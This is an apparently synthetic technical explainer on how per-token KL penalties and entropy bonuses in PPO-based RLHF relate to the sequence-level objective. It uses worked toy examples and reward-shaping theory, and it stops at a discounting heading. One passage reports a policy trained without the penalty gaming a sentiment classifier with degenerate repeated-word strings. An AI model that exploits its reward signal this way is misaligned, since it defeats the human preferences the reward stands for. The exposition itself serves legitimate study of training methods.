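# Per-token KL penalties and entropy bonuses in PPO-based RLHF, and whether they preserve the sequence-level reward

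## How a language model is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, and engineers fit a second network, the reward model, to those comparisons. A reinforcement learning algorithm then alters the language model so that the reward model gives its responses higher scores. Many early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

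The reward model gives one score to a complete response, but a language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and PPO needs a reward for each token. Practitioners usually build these token-level rewards from the single score and a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model departs from an earlier copy of itself. Some add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its probability spread out. Whether training with these terms leads to the same result as training on the single score depends partly on the algebra and partly on how the code is written.

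### Responses and their probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, given the prompt and whatever it has already written. Multiplying those probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response of T tokens, $y_t$ is its t-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The network therefore defines a distribution over next tokens and, through the product, a distribution over complete responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy, written π, is whatever chooses the actions. In RLHF, it is the language model being trained. The reference model, $\pi_{ref}$, is a frozen model, usually the policy's starting point after supervised fine-tuning on human-written responses.

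In a toy example, every response has exactly two tokens. The first is A or B and the second is c or d, so the four possible responses are "A c", "A d", "B c" and "B d". The reference model picks each token with probability 1/2, so each response has probability 1/4. The reward model gives "A c" a score of 2 and the other three a score of 0.

### From comparisons to a score

Real scores have to come from people, who are poor at giving absolute ratings. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at one stage asked labellers to rate responses from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model's output changed. They then switched to asking labellers which of four responses was best.

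Comparisons still have to become numbers. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and makes the probability that a person prefers one response, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$, depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference between two responses' scores is thus the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first to the second. In the toy case, "A c" scores 2 points higher than any rival, so the odds are $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, and a person should prefer "A c" in 88% of comparisons.

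To fit the reward model, engineers modify a language model to output a single number and train it to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this with pairs of summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still gives the loss in the same form. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a variant in which labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. Each ranking yields many overlapping pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

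Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point and developers have to choose it. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores until human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The comparisons do determine the scale. Doubling the scores in the toy case would turn a predicted 88% preference into 98%, which would not fit the data. Some teams rescale anyway. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward to a variance of 1 over the original model's responses, after which a difference in score no longer equals the log odds that one response is preferred to another.

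The reward model's score is an estimate of human preference. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. So a reward model predicts a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would, at least on responses like those in its training data. It may be less accurate on other responses, which is the main reason for the KL penalty.

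### The sequence objective

A policy that simply maximised the expected score would put all its probability on the top-scoring response to each prompt, whether or not the reward model was right about it. RLHF therefore sets a price on moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

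This is the sequence objective. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of the log-ratio $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree everywhere and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

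The objective has a known best policy, and the derivation is short. For one prompt, write the objective as a single average and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum mends that:

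$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ back in gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The term with Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from $\pi^*$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives this derivation, assuming the policy can be any distribution. Ziegler and colleagues had already stated the formula in 2019, and *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) traces proofs back to Peters and Schaal in 2007.

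The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The results for the toy case with β = 1 are as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A c | 0.25 | 2 | 1.847 | 0.711 |
| A d | 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.096 |
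| B c | 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.096 |
| B d | 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.096 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.597, and the maximum of the objective is log 2.597, or 0.954. The reference model scores 0.5, because its average reward is 0.5 and it incurs no penalty. A policy that always wrote "A c" would receive the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log 4, about 1.386, for a net 0.614.

The optimum also determines the probability of every token. The probability of opening with A is 0.711 + 0.096 = 0.807. The probability of c after A is 0.711 / 0.807 = 0.881, while c and d remain equally likely after B. A alone brings no reward, since "A d" scores 0, as do both B responses. Its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.807 only because "A c" is rewarded. To learn these probabilities, a training method that works on tokens has to carry the reward back from the end of the response to earlier tokens.

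Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every entry in the fourth column by the same factor, which cancels, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry score does not affect $\pi^*$. Doubling the reward has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as halving β, because the reward and β affect $\pi^*$ only through their ratio.

### Where the penalty came from

The penalty is older than RLHF on large language models. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises its reward minus a penalty for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to sequence-generating networks in *Sequence Tutor*. They wanted a network that composed melodies to obey the rules of music theory without losing what it had learned from real ones. Their objective was the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the original network. Multiplying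 this by c gives the sequence objective, with c in place of β. They also tried adding only the original network's log-probability to the reward, but the policy that maximises this is deterministic and always picks the single best note at each point. Subtracting the policy's own log-probability as well turns the added term into a KL penalty, and the best policy is then a distribution over many melodies.

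*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) then applied KL control to chatbots that learned from a fixed set of past conversations. Such a system cannot test new replies as it learns, and its reward estimates are least reliable, and often too high, for replies unlike any in the set. The log-probability under the original model kept the chatbot's replies realistic, while the penalty's entropy term countered the tendency of dialogue systems to collapse into a few stock phrases.

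Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from both of these papers when they fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave it three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy from narrowing too far, and it keeps the policy within the range of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style experiments it was also part of the task, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They did not want to maximise the score alone in those experiments, so "preserving the reward" has to mean preserving the whole sequence objective, reward and penalty together.

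They also showed that without the penalty, a policy trained with a sentiment classifier in place of human judgment settled on strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier scored them at about +8, which corresponds to 99.97% confidence that the text is positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus also produced gibberish.

Later work kept the KL penalty but gave fewer reasons for it. Stiennon and colleagues gave two: to encourage exploration and to keep the model's output close to text that the reward model had seen in training. The InstructGPT researchers gave only one, to "mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". For their main models they also added a term for predicting ordinary pretraining text, so those models were not trained to maximise J alone. Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,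 that many teams now switch the penalty off when they train models to reason on problems whose answers a program can check. That fits the earlier concern about overoptimization, since a checker is much harder to exploit than a learned reward.

### What PPO does

The optimum has a formula, but the formula's normalising constant, Z(x), is a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues had the policy write 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about $10^{113}$ continuations. That is too many to add up, and without Z(x) practitioners cannot sample directly from the optimal distribution. They use reinforcement learning instead. They sample responses from the policy, score them, and adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the objective.

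In reinforcement learning terms, a state is the prompt plus the response so far, and an action is the next token. The return from a token is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. A discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less, but Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both set it to 1. Lambert explains that this is because the goal is to improve the completed response. The value function V is the policy's expected return from a state. The advantage of a token is the expected return after choosing it minus the average expected return over the policy's own choices in that state.

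At the start of training in the toy case, the policy equals the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and only the reward contributes to the return. The expected return is 0.5 before the first token, 1 after A and 0 after B, so A has an advantage of +0.5 and B has an advantage of −0.5. After A, token c has an advantage of +1 and d has an advantage of −1. After B, the next token does not affect the reward, so both advantages are zero.

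Advantages tell the algorithm which tokens to make more likely. For a given reward, the gradient of the expected return with respect to the parameters θ is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Each term is the direction that makes one sampled token more probable, weighted by that token's advantage. The formula holds because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Subtracting the value function from the raw return to get $A_t$ reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. It doesn't change the average, because the probabilities in any state sum to one and so the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero.

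In its plain form this method uses each batch of responses for one step. Sampling from a large model is slow, and engineers would like to take several steps per batch, but after the first step the responses come from a slightly outdated policy, $\pi_{old}$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by weighting each token with the ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\pi_{old}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ and then limiting what a change in the ratio can gain:

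$$L^{CLIP}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

Suppose ε = 0.2 and token A had probability 0.5 under $\pi_{old}$ and an advantage of +0.5. Raising its probability to 0.6 brings the ratio to 1.2. Above that the objective is flat, so A contributes no further gradient until the next batch. If updates for other tokens instead lower A's probability to 0.3, the ratio is 0.6, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still favours raising A's probability. The clip removes only the incentive to keep moving in a direction the policy has already moved. At the start of a batch every ratio is 1, so the clipped objective has the same gradient as the plain method. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with neither clip nor penalty.

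They also tested a KL penalty, which did somewhat worse than clipping (0.74 at best). This penalty measures the distance between the new policy and the one that generated the current batch, so it restrains the size of a single update, as clipping does. It differs from the RLHF penalty in the sequence objective, which measures the distance to a fixed reference model and so restrains how far the policy moves over all updates.

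PPO estimates the advantages by training a second network, the value network, to predict the return from each state by squared error, and combining its predictions with the rewards received. The usual method, generalized advantage estimation, starts from the one-step prediction errors $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state before token t and V is the value network's prediction. The advantage estimate at token t is the sum of these errors from t onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ at each step. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value network's parameters separate from the policy's because early updates to the value network could otherwise damage the pretrained language model.

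Ziegler and colleagues tested how close PPO comes to $\pi^*$, using a model with 124 million parameters and a known reward. They estimated the reward that the best policy would earn at a given KL divergence by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million sampled continuations, PPO still earned much less than this estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. The test covered only one small model with 24-token outputs, and the estimate works only at modest divergences, where the reference model still samples good responses often enough. The result suggests that training moves toward $\pi^*$, though a run of ordinary length may stop some way short of it.

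### Four tests for a token-level reward

The symbol $r_t$ in the advantage formula is where the question comes in. The InstructGPT paper describes its training as a bandit problem: a prompt arrives, the policy produces a whole response, one reward comes back and the episode ends. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the same kind of training as a sequence of decisions with one token per step, and then every step needs a reward of its own. The usual choice gives each token a share of the KL penalty and the last token the reward model's score as well. Token-level rewards of this or any other design can be faithful to the sequence objective in four senses:

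1. Same total. For every prompt and every response, the token-level rewards add up to $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}$.
2. Same expected gradient. Averaged over the responses that the policy writes, the algorithm's update equals the gradient of J.
3. Same optimal policy. The policy that the token-level training would reach, if it ran to its end without error, is $\pi^*$.
4. An optimal policy that reflects the preferences. $\pi^*$ itself is a reasonable answer to the comparisons that people made.

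An algorithm can preserve the total reward of every response and still get the gradient and the final policy wrong. This happens if it credits each token only with the reward given at that token and ignores later rewards. In the toy case, the reward of 2 arrives with the closing token, so the opening token gets no credit and the probability of A stays at 0.5. The probability of c after A still rises to 0.881, so "A c" ends up with probability 0.440 instead of the optimal 0.711. Conversely, adding 5 to the reward of every response changes every total but not the expected gradient or the optimum. Doubling both the reward and β doubles the gradient but leads to the same policy.

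The objective can fail the test about preferences even when the token-level rewards are perfect. The comparisons in the toy case imply that people prefer "A c" to any rival 88% of the time, and it is not obvious how a policy should reflect that split. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes "A c" with probability 0.711. At β = 0.05, the value that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports for most of its runs, the same rewards would make "A c" almost certain. The researchers chose β by trying several values, without asking labellers about it, and moved to 0.0325 for their larger reward models because the results were better.

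## The per-token reward and the sequence objective it adds up to

Written out for the t-th token of a response with T tokens, the usual token-level reward is

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\mathbb{1}[t=T]\;r(x,y)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 at every other. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, give this as the reward that open-source PPO libraries such as TRL and OpenRLHF optimise, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, teaches the same recipe. In most systems the last token is a special one that ends the response. It needs a log-ratio like any other token, because the decision to stop there is part of the response's probability.

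Suppose that, partway through training, the policy in the toy example chooses A first with probability 0.6, chooses c after A with probability 0.8, and still chooses evenly between c and d after B. With β = 1, the per-token rewards are as follows.

| Response | Probability | Reward at first token | Reward at second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A c | 0.48 | −0.182 | 1.530 | 1.348 |
| A d | 0.12 | −0.182 | 0.916 | 0.734 |
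| B c | 0.20 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| B d | 0.20 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |

The policy gives A a higher probability than the reference model does (0.6 against 0.5), so the reward for A is −log(0.6/0.5), or −0.182. It gives B a lower probability than the reference model does, so the reward for B is +0.223. The reward for c in "A c" is the score of 2 minus a penalty of 0.470, or 1.530.

### The total for each response

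Adding the per-token rewards over a response gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t=r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}$$

The second step uses only the chain rule of probability. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of theirs. For "A c", the policy's probability is 0.48 and the reference model's is 0.25, which gives 2 − log(0.48/0.25) = 1.348, as in the table. The right-hand side, called the penalised return in this section, is the penalised reward that Ziegler and colleagues defined for a whole response.

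The equality holds for every response and every policy, so the per-token reward passes the same-total test. Its expected total is therefore J(π), and the policy that maximises it is $\pi^*$. This requires a discount factor of 1, because a smaller one would shrink the final score relative to the earlier penalties.

The same identity holds for averages. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, both state it:

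$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

In the example, the divergence at the first token is 0.020. After A it is 0.193, and the policy generates A 60% of the time, so this term contributes 0.116. After B it is zero. The sum, 0.136, is the divergence between the two distributions over whole responses. The average must be over openings sampled from the policy, so a large divergence from the reference model adds nothing to the sum if it comes after text that the policy never generates.

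The coefficient β can change during training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at very different divergences. In some experiments they therefore used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. The identity holds for any value of β, but each change in β changes the objective and therefore $\pi^*$.

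### Why the gradient is exact

The penalised return contains $\log\pi_\theta$, so changing the parameters θ changes both how often the policy writes each response and what each response is worth. PPO ignores the second effect. It records the log-ratios as plain numbers and treats them just as it treats the reward model's score. This looks like an approximation, but the omitted part is zero on average. Writing R(x, y) for the penalised return and applying the product rule to the sum over responses gives

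$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last expectation is zero, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever θ is. Only the first term remains, and it treats R as a fixed number. (Code that differentiates the sampled log-ratio and does nothing else keeps only the zero term, as Tang and Munos warn.)

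To get from whole responses to tokens, write R as the sum of the per-token rewards and $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ as the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The product of the two sums pairs every reward with every token. Many of the pairs contribute nothing. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets out the reason in steps:

1. Fix the text before token t. Averaged over the policy's choices for that token, the gradient of its log-probability is zero.
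2. The log-ratios of earlier tokens depend only on the text before token t, so they are constants in that average.
3. A constant times zero is zero, and averaging over all possible openings leaves it at zero.

A 100-token response has 10,000 pairs, and this removes 4,950 of them. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{s=t}^{T}r_s\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

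The inner sum is the return from token t, which includes the final score and the log-ratio of every token from t onwards. Subtracting the value function from this return gives an advantage, so the per-token reward also passes the gradient test.

Removing the past terms also reduces noise. Tang and Munos trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to match one with 70 billion by minimising the KL divergence between them. The divergence fell faster when they removed the past terms than when they multiplied each response's whole log-ratio by its whole gradient.

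The return credited to a token must also include the penalties on later tokens. After A, the optimal policy writes c with probability 0.881, which gives an average score of 1.762 and an average penalty of 0.328. If the algorithm credited A with the later score but not the later penalty, it would overvalue A, and training would settle on choosing A with probability 0.853 instead of the optimal 0.807.

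The derivation assumes that responses are sampled from the same distribution used to compute the log-probabilities in the reward. Sampling at a different temperature would violate this assumption, because temperature sharpens or flattens the next-token distribution. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a sharper distribution than their pretrained model's, so they built a lower temperature into the model before RL training. This way, they sampled responses and computed log-probabilities from the same distribution.

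The log-ratios also have to be recomputed as the policy changes. If the totals in the table above were held fixed, the policy that maximises them would write "A c" every time, since 1.348 is the largest. Training reaches $\pi^*$ only because the penalty on "A c" rises as the policy writes it more often. PPO recomputes the log-ratios with each new batch, but Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, so the recorded log-ratios are slightly out of date during the later passes.

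### What one token's number measures

An individual per-token reward is a poor guide to the quality of a token. In the example, B earns a reward of 0.223 and A a reward of −0.182, although A is the better opening. The same happens after A, where the unhelpful d earns 0.916. These numbers measure how far the policy's probability for a token has moved from the reference model's. They are positive for tokens that the policy has learned to avoid. The advantages, which include everything that follows, have the right signs:

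| Token | Per-token reward | Return from that token | Policy's average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.182 | 1.225 | 0.824 | +0.401 |
| B | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.824 | −0.601 |
| c after A | 1.530 | 1.530 | 1.407 | +0.123 |
| d after A | 0.916 | 0.916 | 1.407 | −0.491 |

(The return for A is an average over the policy's choices at the second token.)

The positive rewards occur because a single sampled token can have a negative log-ratio, even though the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio under the policy, is never negative. Here the log-ratio is 0.182 for A and −0.223 for B. Weighted by the policy's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they average to 0.020. If negative log-ratios were replaced with zero to prevent the penalty from adding reward, the identity for the total would no longer hold.

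The split across tokens is also artificial because the whole penalty could go on the last token instead. The first token's reward would then be zero, and the second token's would be 1.348 in "A c" and 0.734 in "A d". After A, the return from c would still exceed the return from d by 0.614. Both returns would now include the penalty for A, but it is the same for c and d, so subtracting the average return removes it.

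Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, drop token-level rewards. They treat the whole response as one action and multiply its penalised return by the gradient of its log-probability, arguing that no intermediate token has a true reward of its own. They report that this preserved performance. Zhong and colleagues criticise the usual method for spreading the penalty over every token but giving the learned score only at the end, and they propose learning a reward for each token instead. Their objection is about how easily PPO can learn from such a signal. With exact returns, the expected gradient is the same wherever the penalty is applied, provided that each token's share is applied at that token or later.

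### Moving reward between tokens

A theorem from 1999 describes which changes to a reward are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. They proved that the added reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it is a difference in potential:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

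s and s' are the states before and after an action, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to a state. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, an added reward of any other form can make a worse policy optimal.

When γ = 1, the added rewards along a response sum to Φ(end) − Φ(prompt). If Φ is zero at the end of every response, all responses to a prompt gain the same constant, −Φ(prompt), which doesn't affect $\pi^*$. The exact advantages don't change either, because shaping lowers the return of every possible next token in state s by the same Φ(s).

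If Φ is 1 after A and 0 everywhere else in the toy example, writing A earns an extra 1 and the next token, whichever it is, loses 1. Before penalties, "A c" still totals 2 and "A d" 0. If the 1 were added but never subtracted, those totals would rise to 3 and 1. The optimal policy would then open with A 92% of the time instead of 81%, and it would write "A d" more often even though nobody prefers it.

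*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses potentials to reward a conversational agent turn by turn. The potential is zero before the first turn and after the last. A turn earns credit if it raises the potential, and the final turn receives the outcome's reward minus the credit already given. *RED* (2024) applies the theorem to RLHF, deriving token rewards by reusing the reward model's output layer. It concludes that shaping "preserves alignment with human preferences throughout training", but the theorem shows only that shaping preserves the optimum of the given reward, whether or not that reward reflects what people prefer.

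Each partial response can arise in only one way, by writing its tokens in order. Suppose we add a reward to each token that depends only on the text up to and including that token, and these additions sum to zero over every complete response. Because there is only one path to each partial response, we can define its potential Φ as the sum of the additions so far, and each addition is then the change in Φ from one token to the next. Any such redistribution that preserves every response's total reward is therefore potential-based shaping.

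The last condition matters because a reward placed before the text that earned it may not teach the policy to write that text, even when the total is correct. Suppose an engineer waits until the response is complete and then assigns the score for "A c" to the opening A. After A, the remaining rewards no longer depend on whether the policy writes c or d, so the policy can't learn from the returns to prefer c. Moving reward to a later token doesn't cause this problem, and neither does moving it earlier if the algorithm credits every token with the whole response's return, as Ahmadian and colleagues do.

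*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus repeated at every step, a common way of breaking the theorem's condition, can favour longer sequences. In RLHF, the formula for $\pi^*$ implies that a bonus of b per token multiplies the optimal weight of a T-token response by $e^{bT/\beta}$. With β = 0.05, a bonus of just 0.001 per token would multiply the probability ratio of a response to one 100 tokens shorter by 7.4.

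Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also safe when there is no penalty, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes. With a KL penalty, β must be multiplied by the same number.

The KL penalty itself is not a shaping term, because its total over a response, −β times the response's log-ratio, varies from one response to another. If the total were the same for every response, the policy's probabilities would all be the same multiple of the reference model's, and since both sets sum to 1, the policy would have to equal the reference model. The penalty is meant to change the optimum, in this case from always writing "A c" to writing it with probability 0.711. By the shaping theorem, moving rewards between tokens leaves that penalised optimum unchanged.

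### Equal returns at the optimum

The formula for the optimal policy has a consequence for training. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log Z(x)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so under the optimal policy every response to a prompt has the same penalised return, whatever its score. In the toy example that return is 0.954. The tokens contribute the following amounts, rounded to two decimals.

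| Response | Score | Reward at first token | Reward at second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A c | 2 | −0.48 | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| A d | 0 | −0.48 | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| B c | 0 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| B d | 0 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

"A c" scores 2 points more than "A d", but the policy writes it 7.4 times as often. Because log 7.4 is 2, its penalty is also 2 points larger, which exactly offsets the difference in score.

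The individual entries follow from the soft value of a partial response, which is the best achievable expected reward minus KL penalty from that point on. Here it is 0.954 before the first token, 1.434 after A, and 0 after B or at the end. Brown and colleagues show that, at the optimum, β times a token's log-ratio equals the soft value of choosing that token, including any reward it brings, minus the soft value of the state before it. The per-token reward is therefore the soft value before the token minus the soft value after it. A raises the soft value by 0.479, so its reward is −0.479. B lowers it by 0.954, so its reward is 0.954. The per-token rewards along any response add up to the soft value of the prompt, because the intermediate soft values cancel and the final one is 0.

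So under the optimal policy, the penalty on each token equals the increase in soft value from choosing it, and every advantage is zero. This is true of each sampled token, not just on average, so with an exact value function the gradient is zero, with no sampling noise. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* describe a parallel in ordinary control problems, where using the optimal value function as the potential makes the value of the reshaped problem zero everywhere. Adding the differences in soft value to the rewards in the last table would likewise set every entry to zero.

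Equal returns also identify the optimum. If a policy gives every response some probability and all of them have the same penalised return, solving the equation above for the policy gives $\pi^*$. Nearly equal returns are weaker evidence. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves an upper bound on the size of the gradient that shrinks as the variance of the penalised return shrinks, and this variance can be small far from the optimum. Suppose the reference model wrote "A c" once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model scored it 10 and every other response 0. At β = 1, the optimal policy would write "A c" 69% of the time. But at the start of training the variance of the return is only 0.01, because the policy almost never samples "A c".

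### Whether departures have to be justified locally

Some researchers think a per-token penalty has an effect that a penalty on the whole response would lack. In *PageLLM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with PPO to arrange products on a shopping page. They used a per-token penalty with β = 0.1 and no discounting, and gave the reward at the end of the response. They write that the penalty forces departures from the reference model "to be justified locally rather than on average over the sequence", and that it discourages the policy from concentrating its departure on one conspicuous token. They offer no proof, and their ablation removes parts of the reward but doesn't change the penalty, so it doesn't test this claim.

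The exact return from a token includes its own penalty and everything that follows. At the optimum in the toy example, A has a penalty of 0.48 and brings no reward of its own, but the policy still writes it 81% of the time because the return from the next token offsets the penalty. The summed penalty is also the same, 3β, whether one token has a log-ratio of 3 or 100 tokens each have a log-ratio of 0.03.

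The optimal policy can differ from the reference model at only one token. If the reward model gave 2 to every response that starts with A, the optimal policy would open with A 88% of the time and leave the second token's distribution unchanged from the reference model. An algorithm that ignored later rewards would need each token's immediate reward to offset its KL penalty, and it would not reach $\pi^*$.

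*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes nearly the opposite claim. It studies models that write out their reasoning before answering and are rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. It trains them with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no value network. The paper argues that a token-by-token KL penalty favours concentrating changes in the answer, because each changed reasoning token adds to the penalty. Its penalty uses a different estimate of the divergence that is never negative at any token. Tang and Munos note that this estimate has the same average as the log-ratio, so the expected penalty is still the divergence between distributions over whole responses.

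That argument counts against the claim in *PageLLM*, but it doesn't hold in general either. It compares changing the answer with collapsing the entire reasoning, which would take a large divergence. A policy can instead make the reasoning that leads to the rewarded answer more common. Suppose the first token stands for the reasoning and the second for the answer. The reference model opens with A or B equally often and answers c 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. Responses that end in c get a reward of 2, and all others get 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.80 and answers c in 88% of responses, at a KL divergence of 0.33 from the reference. Reaching the same 88% by changing only the answer token takes a divergence of at least 0.67.

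Under the exact objective, the policy departs from the reference model wherever the choice of token changes the soft value, which may be at one token or many. In practice, GRPO may still change the policy only in the answer, because its usual implementation differentiates the penalty at each token and does not follow this objective's gradient.

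## What PPO's advantage estimates and normalisation change

The per-token reward preserves the total and the expected gradient of the sequence objective when PPO credits each token with the exact return. In practice, PPO estimates advantages with an imperfect value network, and most implementations also rescale, clip or average some of the quantities involved. Some of these steps only add noise, while others either bias the gradient until the value network improves or change the optimal policy.

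### Discounting

With a discount factor γ, the return from the first token is

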